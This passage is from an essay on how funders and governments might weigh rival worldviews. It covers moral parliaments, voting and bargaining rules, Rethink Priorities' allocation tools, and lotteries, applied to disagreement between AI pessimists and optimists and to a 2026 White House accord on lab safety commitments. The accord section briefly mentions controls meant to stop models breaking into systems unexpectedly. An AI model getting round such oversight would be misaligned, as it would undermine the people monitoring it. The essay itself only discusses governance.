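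Credences are also easy to game, because nobody else can check them. A funder who already knows what she wants to fund can adjust them until the procedure supports her. When Rethink Priorities (2026) launched its fund, a commenter named Nick Laing raised a similar worry, objecting that half the research team had advocated for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, that the project's leader had started out in global health, and that people from each cause accuse his organisation of favouring the others. He asked critics to challenge particular numbers, since all of them are public. This works for an input such as how much a chicken's suffering counts, which a critic can compare with research on animals. It works less well for credences, because a critic who thinks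 0.3 is too high has little to test it against.

Headcounts set the weights by survey instead of by the funder's private judgement. She should survey experts if she thinks the number of people who hold a view is evidence that it is true, or whoever her decision affects if she thinks those people have a right to a say. The result depends heavily on whom she surveys, as the roughly tenfold gap between AI researchers and a Harvard audience showed. A camp can also gain weight by urging its members to respond or by influencing who receives the questionnaire.

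Headcounts also hide each person's uncertainty. If a hundred respondents all have a credence of 0.7 in the optimists' worldview and 0.3 in the pessimists', a survey that asks which worldview they identify with most gives the pessimists no seats, while averaging the credences gives them 30. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, describe ways to learn more from each person. Participants can pick from a list of moral theories, state their values as numbers, or choose between pairs of options while a model infers their values. In a 2019 experiment they cite, models inferred from people's choices predicted their later choices better than models based on their stated values, and participants preferred the inferred models.

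A funder can also weight worldviews by their forecasting records. This assumes that success on resolved questions carries over to unresolved ones, which is a large assumption when the question is about an unprecedented catastrophe. A camp can improve its record by choosing easy questions, or by making vague predictions and counting only those that seem to come true. Accurate forecasts also don't guarantee good advice, as Ngo argued, and they aren't evidence that a worldview's values are right.

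To test how much the choice of rule matters, Davis gave every moral theory on a prepared list the same credence. Whoever drew up the list therefore set the weights by choosing which theories to include, even though equal shares look neutral when nobody can defend any other numbers.

The remaining source of weights is how much is at stake according to each worldview. Karnofsky considered stakes when he planned the size of Open Philanthropy's pools, and *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* argues that decisions under moral doubt should depend on both the probability of a theory and how much the options differ under it. Weighting by stakes requires a common scale, and stakes are the easiest source to game because a worldview gets more weight when its claimed stakes are higher. Davis describes an extreme case. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in contractualism, which judges acts by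 principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a credence of 0.001 in a version that gives the same advice but multiplies every stake by 100,000. The inflated version then counts for 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 and the ordinary one for 0.1. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as she can't quite rule out the inflated version. A parliament with vote trading uses stakes more safely, since they affect where delegates use their votes but not how many votes they have.

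### Splitting one camp into three

If every worldview gets an equal share of the power, a camp gains power when it is divided into more versions. Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.4 in the pessimists' worldview and 0.6 in the optimists'. She then notices that pessimists disagree about whether the catastrophe would be a sudden loss of control, a gradual one, or an attack by people using AI. Her opinion about the danger has not changed, but some rules now give the pessimists a different share. The table shows their share under each rule.

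| Rule | One version of each worldview | Pessimists split into three | Optimists split into two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats for each version | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Favourite theory | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Seats in proportion to credence | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Nash product with credences as exponents | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Under the favourite-theory rule, splitting a camp into several versions can only hurt it, because each version has less credence than the whole camp. Splitting has no effect under proportional seats or the credence-weighted Nash product, because the versions share the seats or exponents the camp already had.

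This immunity can fail when the versions want different projects, because their delegates may then split the vote, as Kira's did over dinner. If each version spends its own share, the pessimists still control 40% of the money, but it is divided into three pots that may each be too small for a large project.

The list can also affect the credences themselves. Investors tend to put more of their savings into bonds when more of the funds on offer are bond funds. A funder who assigns credences to four versions of pessimism and one of optimism may likewise put too much credence in pessimism, and a proportional rule would then give it too much of the budget. She can reduce the problem by dividing her credence between the broad camps before dividing it among the versions within each. Her credences may still depend on which camps she starts from, such as "AI is a tool" and "AI is an agent", or "soon"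 and "late".

### The Moral Parliament Tool as an experiment

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool, released in 2024, lets users keep the weights fixed and change only the rule. Its delegates divide money among 19 imaginary charitable projects, ranging from tuberculosis treatment to support for the arts.

Each worldview has scores from 0 to 1 that cover which creatures matter, whether future people count, whether preventing harm matters more than creating good, and whether pleasure, flourishing or justice makes an outcome good. Other settings cover attitudes to risk. The designers then estimate what proportion of each project's benefits falls under each heading. If 90% of a project's benefits go to humans and 10% to mammals and birds, a delegate who scores humans at 1 and those animals at 0.5 counts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the benefits, while a Kantian delegate, who gives animals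 no weight, counts 90%.

The tool combines these figures with the project's *scale*, the amount of good it would do if it succeeded and one valued all its effects fully. It also adjusts for the chance that the project fails, does far better than expected or backfires. This gives every project a score on every worldview, and the user can apply any of the available rules to these scores.

Rethink Priorities based the seats on the 2019 survey of effective altruists. About 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology, the view that acts should be judged by duties and rules. The remaining 9.5% chose "other". Of the utilitarians, 25% leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, so the team gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarians and a quarter of those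 to negative utilitarians. The other seats took more interpretation. The team gave many of them to egalitarianism, to represent effective altruists who focus on how people treat animals, although egalitarianism was not an option in the survey question.

The delegates chose among nine projects, three each from global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Rule | What it funded |
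|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Mostly projects against global catastrophes |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Projects from every cause, with little for standard global health |
| Moral marketplace | A very wide spread |
| Nash bargaining | Nearly the same spread as the marketplace |

The favourite theory was a form of consequentialism that counts future people fully, so it favoured very large projects. Under expected choiceworthiness, money went wherever the stakes were very high according to some worldviews. The team included diminishing returns, which encourage spreading money across projects, but found the same general pattern without them.

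Part of this contrast comes from how the rules work. Ranked-choice delegates vote on single projects, so that rule can never split the money, while the marketplace must split it whenever worldviews have different favourites. The experiment therefore can't show which allocation is best, but it does show that a funder with completely settled beliefs about ethics and the projects could still give everything to shrimp or divide the money among all three causes, depending on the rule.

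A second test multiplied the assumed scale of the Cassandra Fund, the imaginary campaign for laws against existential threats, by ten and left the other assumptions unchanged. The fund then did well instead of poorly under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Some delegates represent a view on which only people alive today matter, so increasing the value of the future doesn't change their scores. Approval voting counts how many delegates find an option good enough, so a project gains little when only some delegates rate it higher.

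That increase is well within the uncertainty about the project. The team says the value of averting a catastrophe depends on how long and happy the future would be and on how much credit the project deserves. It chose the starting scales partly because they led worldviews to rank the projects in intuitive ways, so the Cassandra Fund's poor first result is weak evidence against such campaigns. Other facts matter as much as scale. If the campaign had no risk of backfiring and a 10% chance of success, about half the worldviews would rank it first even at a modest scale. The team concludes that, for a community like this one, uncertainty about the main facts is at least as important as uncertainty about ethics.

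This makes the tool hard to apply to the AI dispute. The tool stores beliefs about facts in each project's description, which all the delegates share, so AI pessimists and optimists with the same values would give every project the same score and behave as a single camp. To keep them apart, a user would have to give each camp its own estimates of what the projects achieve.

### Results since 2025

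In 2025 Rethink Priorities released a version that lets users replace the worldviews, projects and scoring headings by editing a spreadsheet. It built sample parliaments for healthcare, global health charities, farmed animals and the growth of effective altruism. In its farmed animal parliament, shrimp won under both ranked-choice voting and the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each delegate ranks it. Rethink Priorities calls the examples a proof of concept that depends on contentious assumptions, including how likely each animal is to be sentient.

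The choice of rule seems to matter most when no worldview clearly leads, which is likely if Davis is right that credences should be low. In the healthcare parliament, six imaginary participants, each with one seat, divide a grant for fighting COVID-19 among five projects. Following the favourite theory gives no answer, because no theory has more seats than the others. Expected choiceworthiness gives everything to research on a new vaccine, which two of the six participants favour very strongly. Approval voting divides the money between vaccine research and a campaign to encourage vaccination, although only half the participants approve of that result. The marketplace funds every project except the enforcement of mask mandates. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied participant as well off as possible, spreads the money almost evenly. But when Clatterbuck and colleagues added more delegates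 who shared the first two participants' views, nearly every rule favoured vaccine research. The bargaining rules' results changed least, because the minority still controlled some of the money.

A few delegates with extreme values can also have much more influence under some rules than others. In the global health parliament, some people may value saving a life so highly that no gain in income could outweigh it. Suppose 90 people value a life at 100 units and 10 value it at a million. The median is 100, the same as it would be without the ten, while the mean is 100,090. Rethink Priorities notes that such people would have very little influence on a median but could have much more under approval voting or expected choiceworthiness. Pessimists about AI are in a similar position when they count everyone who might live in the future.

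In 2025, Davis returned to the original tool and gave equal credence to every theory in it. By changing only the rule, he could send at least 75% of the money, and in some cases nearly 100%, to global health, to animal welfare or to preventing catastrophes. When he added a tenth project, on cruel methods of pest control, the Borda rule's allocation changed substantially and most of the others changed slightly.

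Under the Borda rule, an option earns a point from each delegate for every option that delegate ranks below it, so adding a similar option can change the winner. Suppose 60 delegates prefer safety research to faster deployment and 40 prefer the reverse. Safety research wins by 60 points to 40. If someone adds a second deployment project that everyone ranks just below the first, safety research earns 60 × 2 = 120 points, but the first deployment project earns 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 and wins. A camp could therefore win by proposing several copies of its project, much as it could gain seats by splitting itself into several versions.

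Most rules also leave further choices open. Approval voting needs a threshold for what counts as good enough, and Davis says there is no natural one. Expected choiceworthiness needs a policy on extreme values, which a statistician might drop, shrink or keep depending on where they came from. Bargaining needs an assumption about how stubborn the delegates are. Davis asks whether a delegate who demands the whole budget is more like a tough coalition partner or a terrorist, whom real parliaments often exclude.

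The fund that Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026 applies this research to real donations. It divides money among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, including one for AI safety. Its model used 14 worldviews and up to nine rules at launch, and now uses six rules. Unlike the 2024 tool, the model lets worldviews differ about facts. At launch, for example, it cut the score of every fund unrelated to AI risk by 30% under a worldview with a 30% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe. The first round distributed more than $700,000, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

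Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example of how much the rules' results can differ. Two worldviews that value only humans, including future generations, must divide $10 million. One, with a credence of 0.2, accepts each fund's calculated expected effects. The other, with a credence of 0.8, largely ignores the most optimistic 2.5% of estimates. If each worldview spends a share of the money equal to its credence, $8 million goes to the charity evaluator GiveWell and $2 million to a biosecurity fund, Sentinel Bio. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness sends all $10 million to Sentinel Bio.

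| Fund | Score on the accepting worldview | Score on the sceptical worldview |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

On these figures, expected choiceworthiness gives the whole budget to biosecurity if credence in the accepting worldview is above about 0.044, and to GiveWell if it is below that. The AI safety fund gets nothing at any credence. Nearly all its expected benefit comes from the most optimistic estimates, and without them the model scores it as harmful, so its total is negative unless credence in the accepting worldview is above 0.96. A reasonable person could easily have a credence on either side of 0.044, and that difference would decide where her whole budget goes.

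### Choosing a rule needs a rule

For its fund, Rethink Priorities assigns a credence to each rule, works out how each would split the whole budget, and takes the weighted average. It also advises against giving any rule more than half of the credence. If a funder gave a credence of 0.6 to the proportional split in the last example and 0.4 to expected choiceworthiness, biosecurity would get 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 100% = 52%. Expected choiceworthiness would control only 40% of the money, however large the numbers in its calculation are.

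But averaging the rules is itself a rule. The funder could instead follow the rule she finds most plausible, which would give biosecurity 20%. She seems to need yet another rule to decide between these approaches. The Happier Lives Institute paper lists this regress among the open problems for bargaining. In this example, the disagreement shrinks at the higher level. The two original rules are 80 percentage points apart, while the results of averaging them and of following the more plausible one are 32 points apart. Any higher rule that only picks or mixes the answers below it must stay within their range. This limits the disagreement but doesn't determine which split within the range she should choose.

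One reply is to prefer options that do well under many rules. In the earlier budget example, every version of bargaining gave all the money to shared security testing when credences were equal, so a funder could support it without deciding which version was right. But often no option clearly does best across the rules. Davis expects that someone unsure about both theories and rules would not strongly favour any of the three causes. Counting rules also brings back the problem of splitting camps. Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace gave nearly the same allocation for the effective altruists, so counting them separately gives extra weight to a wide spread.

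A funder can also reject rules with demonstrable faults. Gustafsson objects that following the favourite theory can lead to plans that are worse by every theory's standards. The same objection applies to the Borda rule and to methods that rescale theories to the same variance. This still leaves competing rules. Expected choiceworthiness avoids that fault but can be fanatical. Davis thinks most of these debates end with every position having some implausible consequence and people disagreeing about which one they can accept.

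Sensitivity tests are a more practical reply. A funder can run her decision under several rules, credences and estimates and see where it changes. In the last example, she doesn't need an exact credence if she is sure it is well above 0.044. If the decision never changes, she can ignore the regress. If it does change, she knows which question deserves more research. Rethink Priorities reports that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can move a significant part of the allocation. Someone who runs a hundred tests can publish only the ten that favour her project, so she should list the tests before running them.

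The same precaution applies to the rule. If a foundation chooses its rule before it knows which worldview the rule will favour, nobody can pick a rule to get the answer they want. This is hard to arrange when people already know the camps. AI pessimists who expect to be a minority and optimists with a majority can both see that following the favourite theory would give the pessimists nothing. Fixing the rule early therefore works best in an institution that will last long enough for its majorities to change. Davis observes that for many other inputs, nobody on his team could predict how a change would affect the result, which makes deliberate bias harder.

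Groups could also ask their members. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest surveying participants about which rule seems fairest, and having them rank the rules' recommendations without knowing which rule produced each. Moore and colleagues provided early evidence of this kind with their experiment on medical costs, in which people preferred the Nash product to the largest sum. A member of the Rethink Priorities team thinks the choice depends on what kind of community people want to be, and on whether democratic ideals should govern its decisions. That is a good answer for a government or a foundation with many members. It helps less when a single donor shares the values of both AI camps and is uncertain only about the facts, because she doesn't need to be fair to her own hypotheses.

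### Averaging needs arbitrary choices too

A funder who averages probabilities instead of bargaining also has to decide whose estimates to include, how to weight them and which average to use, so the need for such choices is not by itself a reason to avoid bargaining. The table applies four combinations of these choices to the final medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. The odds are the chance of a catastrophe divided by the chance of none.

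| Weights | Ordinary average | Geometric average of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| 90% sceptics, 10% concerned | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The safety measure in the earlier example costs 5 units and is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. A funder would adopt it under one combination and reject it under the other three. The four results differ by a factor of about fifty, and the table doesn't account for the choice of which experts to ask. Choosing weights raises the same difficulties as allocating seats in a parliament. For instance, if the funder gives every expert equal weight, a camp can gain influence by getting more of its members onto the panel.

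Averaging has the advantage that its methods are easier to test. Forecasters can apply different averages to thousands of resolved questions and see which came closest to the truth. No comparable test exists for a rule that combines values, because nobody can check how much a future generation is worth. This favours averaging when a dispute really is about a single probability. The advantage is smaller for extinction, because a method that does well on elections and product launches may do badly on an event that has never happened.

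## Decisions that cannot be split, and camps with unequal power

A funder can hedge by dividing her money, whichever rule she picks. A government deciding whether to pause development of the most powerful AI systems cannot hedge this way. If a quarter of its advisers wanted a pause, it could stop a quarter of the laboratories, but a catastrophe caused by any of the others would affect people in every camp. To bargain over such a decision, the camps need something other than money to divide.

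### Lottery tickets

For all-or-nothing choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a lottery. Each theory's representative in their moral marketplace gets a *lottery ticket* instead of a share of the money, with a chance of winning equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The winner decides what happens. Before the draw, the representatives may sign contracts about what they will do if they win, each seeking the highest expected value by its own theory's standards. This is close to proportional chances voting in the moral parliament, except that the Nash solution selects the contract.

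In the Mining Safari example, ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A of a flooding mine and twenty canaries are trapped in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it and drowns all those in the other. If the decision-maker blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. She is evenly divided between Peter Singer's utilitarianism, according to which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's view, according to which it counts a quarter as much.

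| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Half-block both | 0 | 0 |

If she treated her bricks like money and split them in proportion to her credences, she would half-block both shafts and get the worst result on both views. In a lottery with no contract, Singer's representative would block B after winning, and Kagan's would block A. An even draw is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 on Singer's view and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on Kagan's. If both promise to block neither shaft whoever wins, they get 16 and 8, so both sign. (The survivors actually add up to 18 and 9, which makes the deal better still, but the paper uses 16 and 8.) The promise suits both sides only if her credence in Singer's view is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, one side's chances in the draw are too good to give up completely.

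The Trolley case is harder. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. The bystander has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a half-measure in which she dangles George's legs over the track, so that he survives and the trolley stops in time to save one stranger. But the theory that forbids pushing would count this as a complete violation of his rights. One theory's representative wants the push to be as likely as possible and the other's wants it to be as unlikely as possible, so they have nothing to trade. They sign no contract, and George has a 10% chance of being pushed.

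It seems odd that a random draw could make killing George the appropriate act for someone who is 90% sure it would be a grave wrong. Newberry and Ord had the same worry about lotteries that select an option almost everyone rejects. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about the lottery, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore offer a variant without chance. As in the moral parliament, bargaining proceeds as if a draw will decide, but the decision-maker then takes the option the draw would most probably have produced, or any of them if several tie. Nothing changes in Mining Safari, because the contract already settles the matter, and in Trolley she leaves George alone. They defend this variant by arguing that a theory about acting under moral doubt should give people a definite plan, but they don't choose between the two versions.

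The variant shares the parliament's weakness that a minority without a deal loses. The bystander would leave George alone whether her credence that she should push him were 1% or 49%. In both versions, the number of strangers on the track also makes no difference. That may be tolerable when the theories disagree about whether numbers can ever justify killing. But if she were sure that they can and doubted only how many people were on the track, ignoring the number would be reckless, because a 10% chance of saving a million lives would be a very good reason to push him. The dispute over AI is mostly factual in this way, so a minister who shares both camps' values and is unsure only about the odds should not decide on a pause by lottery or by majority.

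### Pause, proceed or go slowly

Lottery tickets suit a government better when the camps are groups of citizens who each have a claim to influence the decision, or when the camps differ over values as well as facts. Suppose such a government gives pessimists a weight of 0.25 and optimists 0.75, and each camp scores the options in its own units.

| Option | Pessimists (0.25) | Optimists (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
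| Pause | 10 | 0 |
| Proceed | 0 | 10 |
| Proceed slowly with safeguards | 6 | 8 |

If a pause and full speed are the only options, the case has the same structure as Trolley. Raising the chance of a pause helps the pessimists and hurts the optimists, so the two camps have no deal to make. The government can either gamble, with a 25% chance of a pause, or follow the variant without chance and proceed at full speed. The gamble is worth 2.5 to the pessimists and 7.5 to the optimists. Under the variant without chance, the pessimists get nothing, as they would if the government followed its favourite theory.

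If the government chooses to gamble, it also has to decide how often to draw lots. With a single draw whose result is permanent, the pessimists have a 25% chance of a lasting pause. With a draw every year, development would stop in about a quarter of the years, but the chance of ten paused years in a row would be less than one in a million. Pessimists who think that a few years at full speed would be enough to cause a catastrophe should insist on a single draw.

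The option of going slowly changes the result, because it is worth 6 to the pessimists and 8 to the optimists, and both prefer it to the gamble. With equal exponents, the Nash solution is a contract to go slowly that leaves a one-in-six chance of proceeding at full speed. This contract gains the pessimists 2.5 units over the gamble and the optimists about 0.8. The product of those gains is larger than under a firm promise to go slowly, which would gain them 3.5 and 0.5. Few governments would sign a contract that leaves this to chance. Under the variant without chance, the government takes the more likely outcome and goes slowly.

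That verdict holds as long as the optimists' weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.85. Averaging is more sensitive to the weights here. If the two camps' units were comparable, proceeding and going slowly would both score 7.5, and any further weight for the optimists would lead the government to proceed.

The scores matter more than the weights. Each camp will accept a middle option outright only if it scores higher than that camp's prospects in the draw, which are 2.5 for the pessimists and 7.5 for the optimists. A pessimist as gloomy about alignment as Yudkowsky may think that safeguards only postpone the disaster, and score going slowly at 1. No contract could then be better than the draw for both camps. A compromise on AI therefore needs safeguards that moderate pessimists believe would work, with drawbacks that optimists will accept.

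Both camps' willingness to compromise also depends on the fallback if they fail to agree, which here is a lottery. If the fallback were to proceed, the optimists would already have their best result and would accept nothing else. If it were a pause, the pessimists could veto any alternative. The same middle option would lose in both cases.

A camp in that position might still trade away its advantage if the camps are also bargaining over other issues. If the fallback is to proceed, the optimists lose 2 units from going slowly and the pessimists gain 6. The pessimists could offer a concession, such as their votes for public research funding, that is worth more than 2 to the optimists and loses the pessimists less than 6. If the fallback is a pause, the optimists gain 8 from going slowly and the pessimists lose 4, so the pessimists would want compensation. The policy is the same in both cases,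 but the fallback determines which camp compensates the other.

### Measures that both camps already want

Two widely read works published in April 2025 set out opposite expectations for AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described AI that soon automates AI research and then transforms the world within years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI with electricity and the internet and expected its effects to arrive gradually. There is some evidence that a middle ground between these views exists, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, has a section on why it is hard to find.

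Two months later, authors from both sides published a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, at which people from both sides looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they failed to find any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then wrote a first draft from his conversations with the others, and they revised it until everyone was satisfied. It lists eleven points of agreement, and the last six concern policy:

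- Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence against dangerous AI.
- Current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers need better protection.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
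- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The camps agreed without bargaining, since each person signed what he already believed and gave nothing up. The essay presents its point about spreading AI through the economy as an opinion both camps share, partly because wider use teaches people about AI's risks, and not as a concession by the pessimists in return for audits. The essay supports Ngo's claim that plans can be compatible when the beliefs behind them are not. Its signatories could endorse audits without settling whether AI research will automate itself, because audits are useful either way.

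The signatories' views are closer together than those of the whole field. Narayanan and Kapoor take AI's risks seriously enough to want controls that work even if alignment fails, so they are far from putting the risk at zero. Nobody at the other extreme signed, and the essay makes no recommendation about a pause. The agreement also covers only the period before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. When they signed, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They think solving alignment becomes essential at that point because other controls will fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those controls more. A government would then no longer be able to use the joint list to decide what to do, at the time when the decision was most important.

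### Laboratories that can act alone

The decision-maker sets the power of imaginary delegates, but real camps have unequal power because a pause needs everyone's cooperation while one laboratory can proceed alone. If six laboratories each independently had a 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause, the chance that all six would keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The fallback if bargaining fails is therefore much closer to proceeding than to a lottery, whatever credence anyone has in the pessimists' worldview.

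This can trap laboratories even when they would all like to slow down. Suppose two laboratories each get 8 if both go slowly and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Derek Parfit's name for this pattern, an *Each-We Dilemma*, when they discuss Procreation, where an imaginary contract solves the problem. A contract between companies needs someone to enforce it, which is harder than collecting a loan between two pools of one funder's money.

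In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Putting the agreement into practice was harder, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the companies said the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against the companies if they tried to slow development.

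Threats like this change what each option is worth. If companies value going slowly at 8 and expect prosecution to take away 3 units, the option falls to 5, below the 7.5 that optimists could expect from a lottery. A threat can also work by making the fallback worse. Suppose the pessimists credibly threaten to file a wave of lawsuits if talks fail, which would leave the optimists 3 units worse off and themselves 1. The fallback lottery is then worth 1.5 instead of 2.5 to the pessimists, and 4.5 instead of 7.5 to the optimists. The Nash solution moves from a five-in-six chance of going slowly to a certainty, and the pessimists expect 6 units instead of 5 without having to sue. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail in the moral parliament, but while a philosopher can set that rule for an imagined parliament, nobody can impose it on presidents, companies or campaigners.

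Real parties can also lie about what they want. Newberry and Ord cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that most voting systems sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences. They avoid the problem by stipulating how their delegates behave. In the pause case, the optimists gain a lot by exaggerating how much they lose from safeguards. If they claim that going slowly is worth only 5 to them instead of 8, the Nash contract gives it a 46% chance and proceeding a 54% chance. The variant that doesn't use chance then selects proceeding, which is worth 10 to them. Outsiders would struggle to catch the lie, because the laboratories know far better than anyone else what a six-month delay would cost them. Independent audits could help with this as well as with safety, if the auditors could see the companies' plans and accounts.

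### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

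The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety-monitoring team inside the company | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls on models | End of 2026 |
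| Bring minimum company standards for the controls into force | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The controls are meant to stop models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary. Stan adds that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reports much later.

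The accord includes a weak version of one proposal in the joint essay, outside auditing. The essay would make disclosure compulsory and have auditors test models regularly during training and again at the end. The December commitments include neither the essay's protections for whistleblowers and independent researchers nor any limit on the pace of development, although Amodei had asked for a slowdown less than three weeks before the signing. After the meeting he said that ways of addressing AI's risks were still under discussion.

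The parties to the accord were six companies and a president, so it was not a bargain between risk camps. Amodei takes the risk seriously, but he signed as the head of a company that sells AI. If there was a trade, it was between industry and government. Austin points out that the accord approves of regular meetings where the companies set safety standards, which looks like a partial exemption from antitrust law. In return, the administration got promises of self-policing without having to support legislation, which Trump opposes.

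That trade was insecure. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, revealed the morning after the signing that his agency was already investigating several signatories. He later joined the task force that oversees the accord and attended the December meeting. Austin reads this as a threat held in reserve, which would let the government approve the coordination it likes and punish any that slows development. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, but a company lawyer would have to take the possibility seriously.

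When one side can act alone, the pause example predicts something like a voluntary accord. Suppose the companies score the options as the optimists do, and an unenforced promise is worth 9.5 to them. If they were certain they could otherwise proceed freely, which is worth 10 to them, they would sign nothing. If they see a 10% chance that an accident or an election will force a pause, proceeding is worth only 9, so they will sign the weak promise. They will still reject real safeguards, which are worth 8, unless they put the chance of a forced pause above 20%. The pessimists also gain, because the promise is worth 1.5 to them and a 10% chance of a pause is worth only 1. On these numbers the accord is a Pareto improvement, but it leaves the pessimists with less than the 2.5 they would expect from a lottery weighted by the government's credences.

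### Whether such a bargain is legitimate

An agreement that reflects real power has every party's consent, leaves each better off than it would have been otherwise, and gives each a reason to keep its word. An agreement that ignored the laboratories' ability to act alone might collapse as soon as one of them used it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, and companies that have hired auditors and formed oversight teams may find stricter rules easier to accept later.

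But agreement among the parties does not justify the position from which they started. The optimists in the example have a strong bargaining position because laboratories can build AI without asking anyone. That ability is not evidence that AI is safe, and it does not show that the laboratories are entitled to impose the risk. In ordinary bargaining over a wage or a house, either side can walk away without harming third parties, but a laboratory that walks away from talks about AI safety may expose everyone to the danger under discussion.

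Most of the people exposed to the risk had no part in negotiating the accord. Austin quotes Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and for people's freedom to use it, and objects that nobody elected him to make that trade. The trade depends on how much risk is acceptable, a question on which technical experts have no special authority. In polls that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The 63% probably includes people who mainly dislike data centres, so it does not measure how many fear a catastrophe. Even so, the position with the least influence on the accord may have had majority support.

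Outside the talks, campaigners have launched Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will coordinate incident reports and tests of models before release. They say it is modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin replies that the brokers' body works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and the new authority has no such supervisor. Citizens of other countries and future generations have even less say than the American public.

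In the moral marketplace, by contrast, representatives begin with what Kaczmarek and colleagues call a "fair share" of the decision-maker's resources, whatever power their supporters have in the world. In decisions about AI, a *notional entitlement* of this kind would give each camp a stake, whether or not it owned any computers.

The main reason to use notional entitlements is that they keep the outcome from depending on facts unrelated to who is right or who bears the risk. They also prevent any party from improving its starting share by threatening to sue, prosecute or race. And they can represent people who cannot negotiate, such as future generations, because a moral parliament can seat a theory that counts their interests.

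The right entitlements depend on who is deciding. A foundation or a single official who is unsure what to believe can set them by credence, since the camps stand for their own hypotheses. In a public decision, no single person's credences decide the matter and citizens have a claim to equal treatment, so each person should get an equal share. If each camp got an equal share instead, a tiny camp would have as much say as a huge one, and any camp could gain influence by splitting into several. Equal shares per person also answer the complaint that ordinary people would bear a risk without having any say in it.

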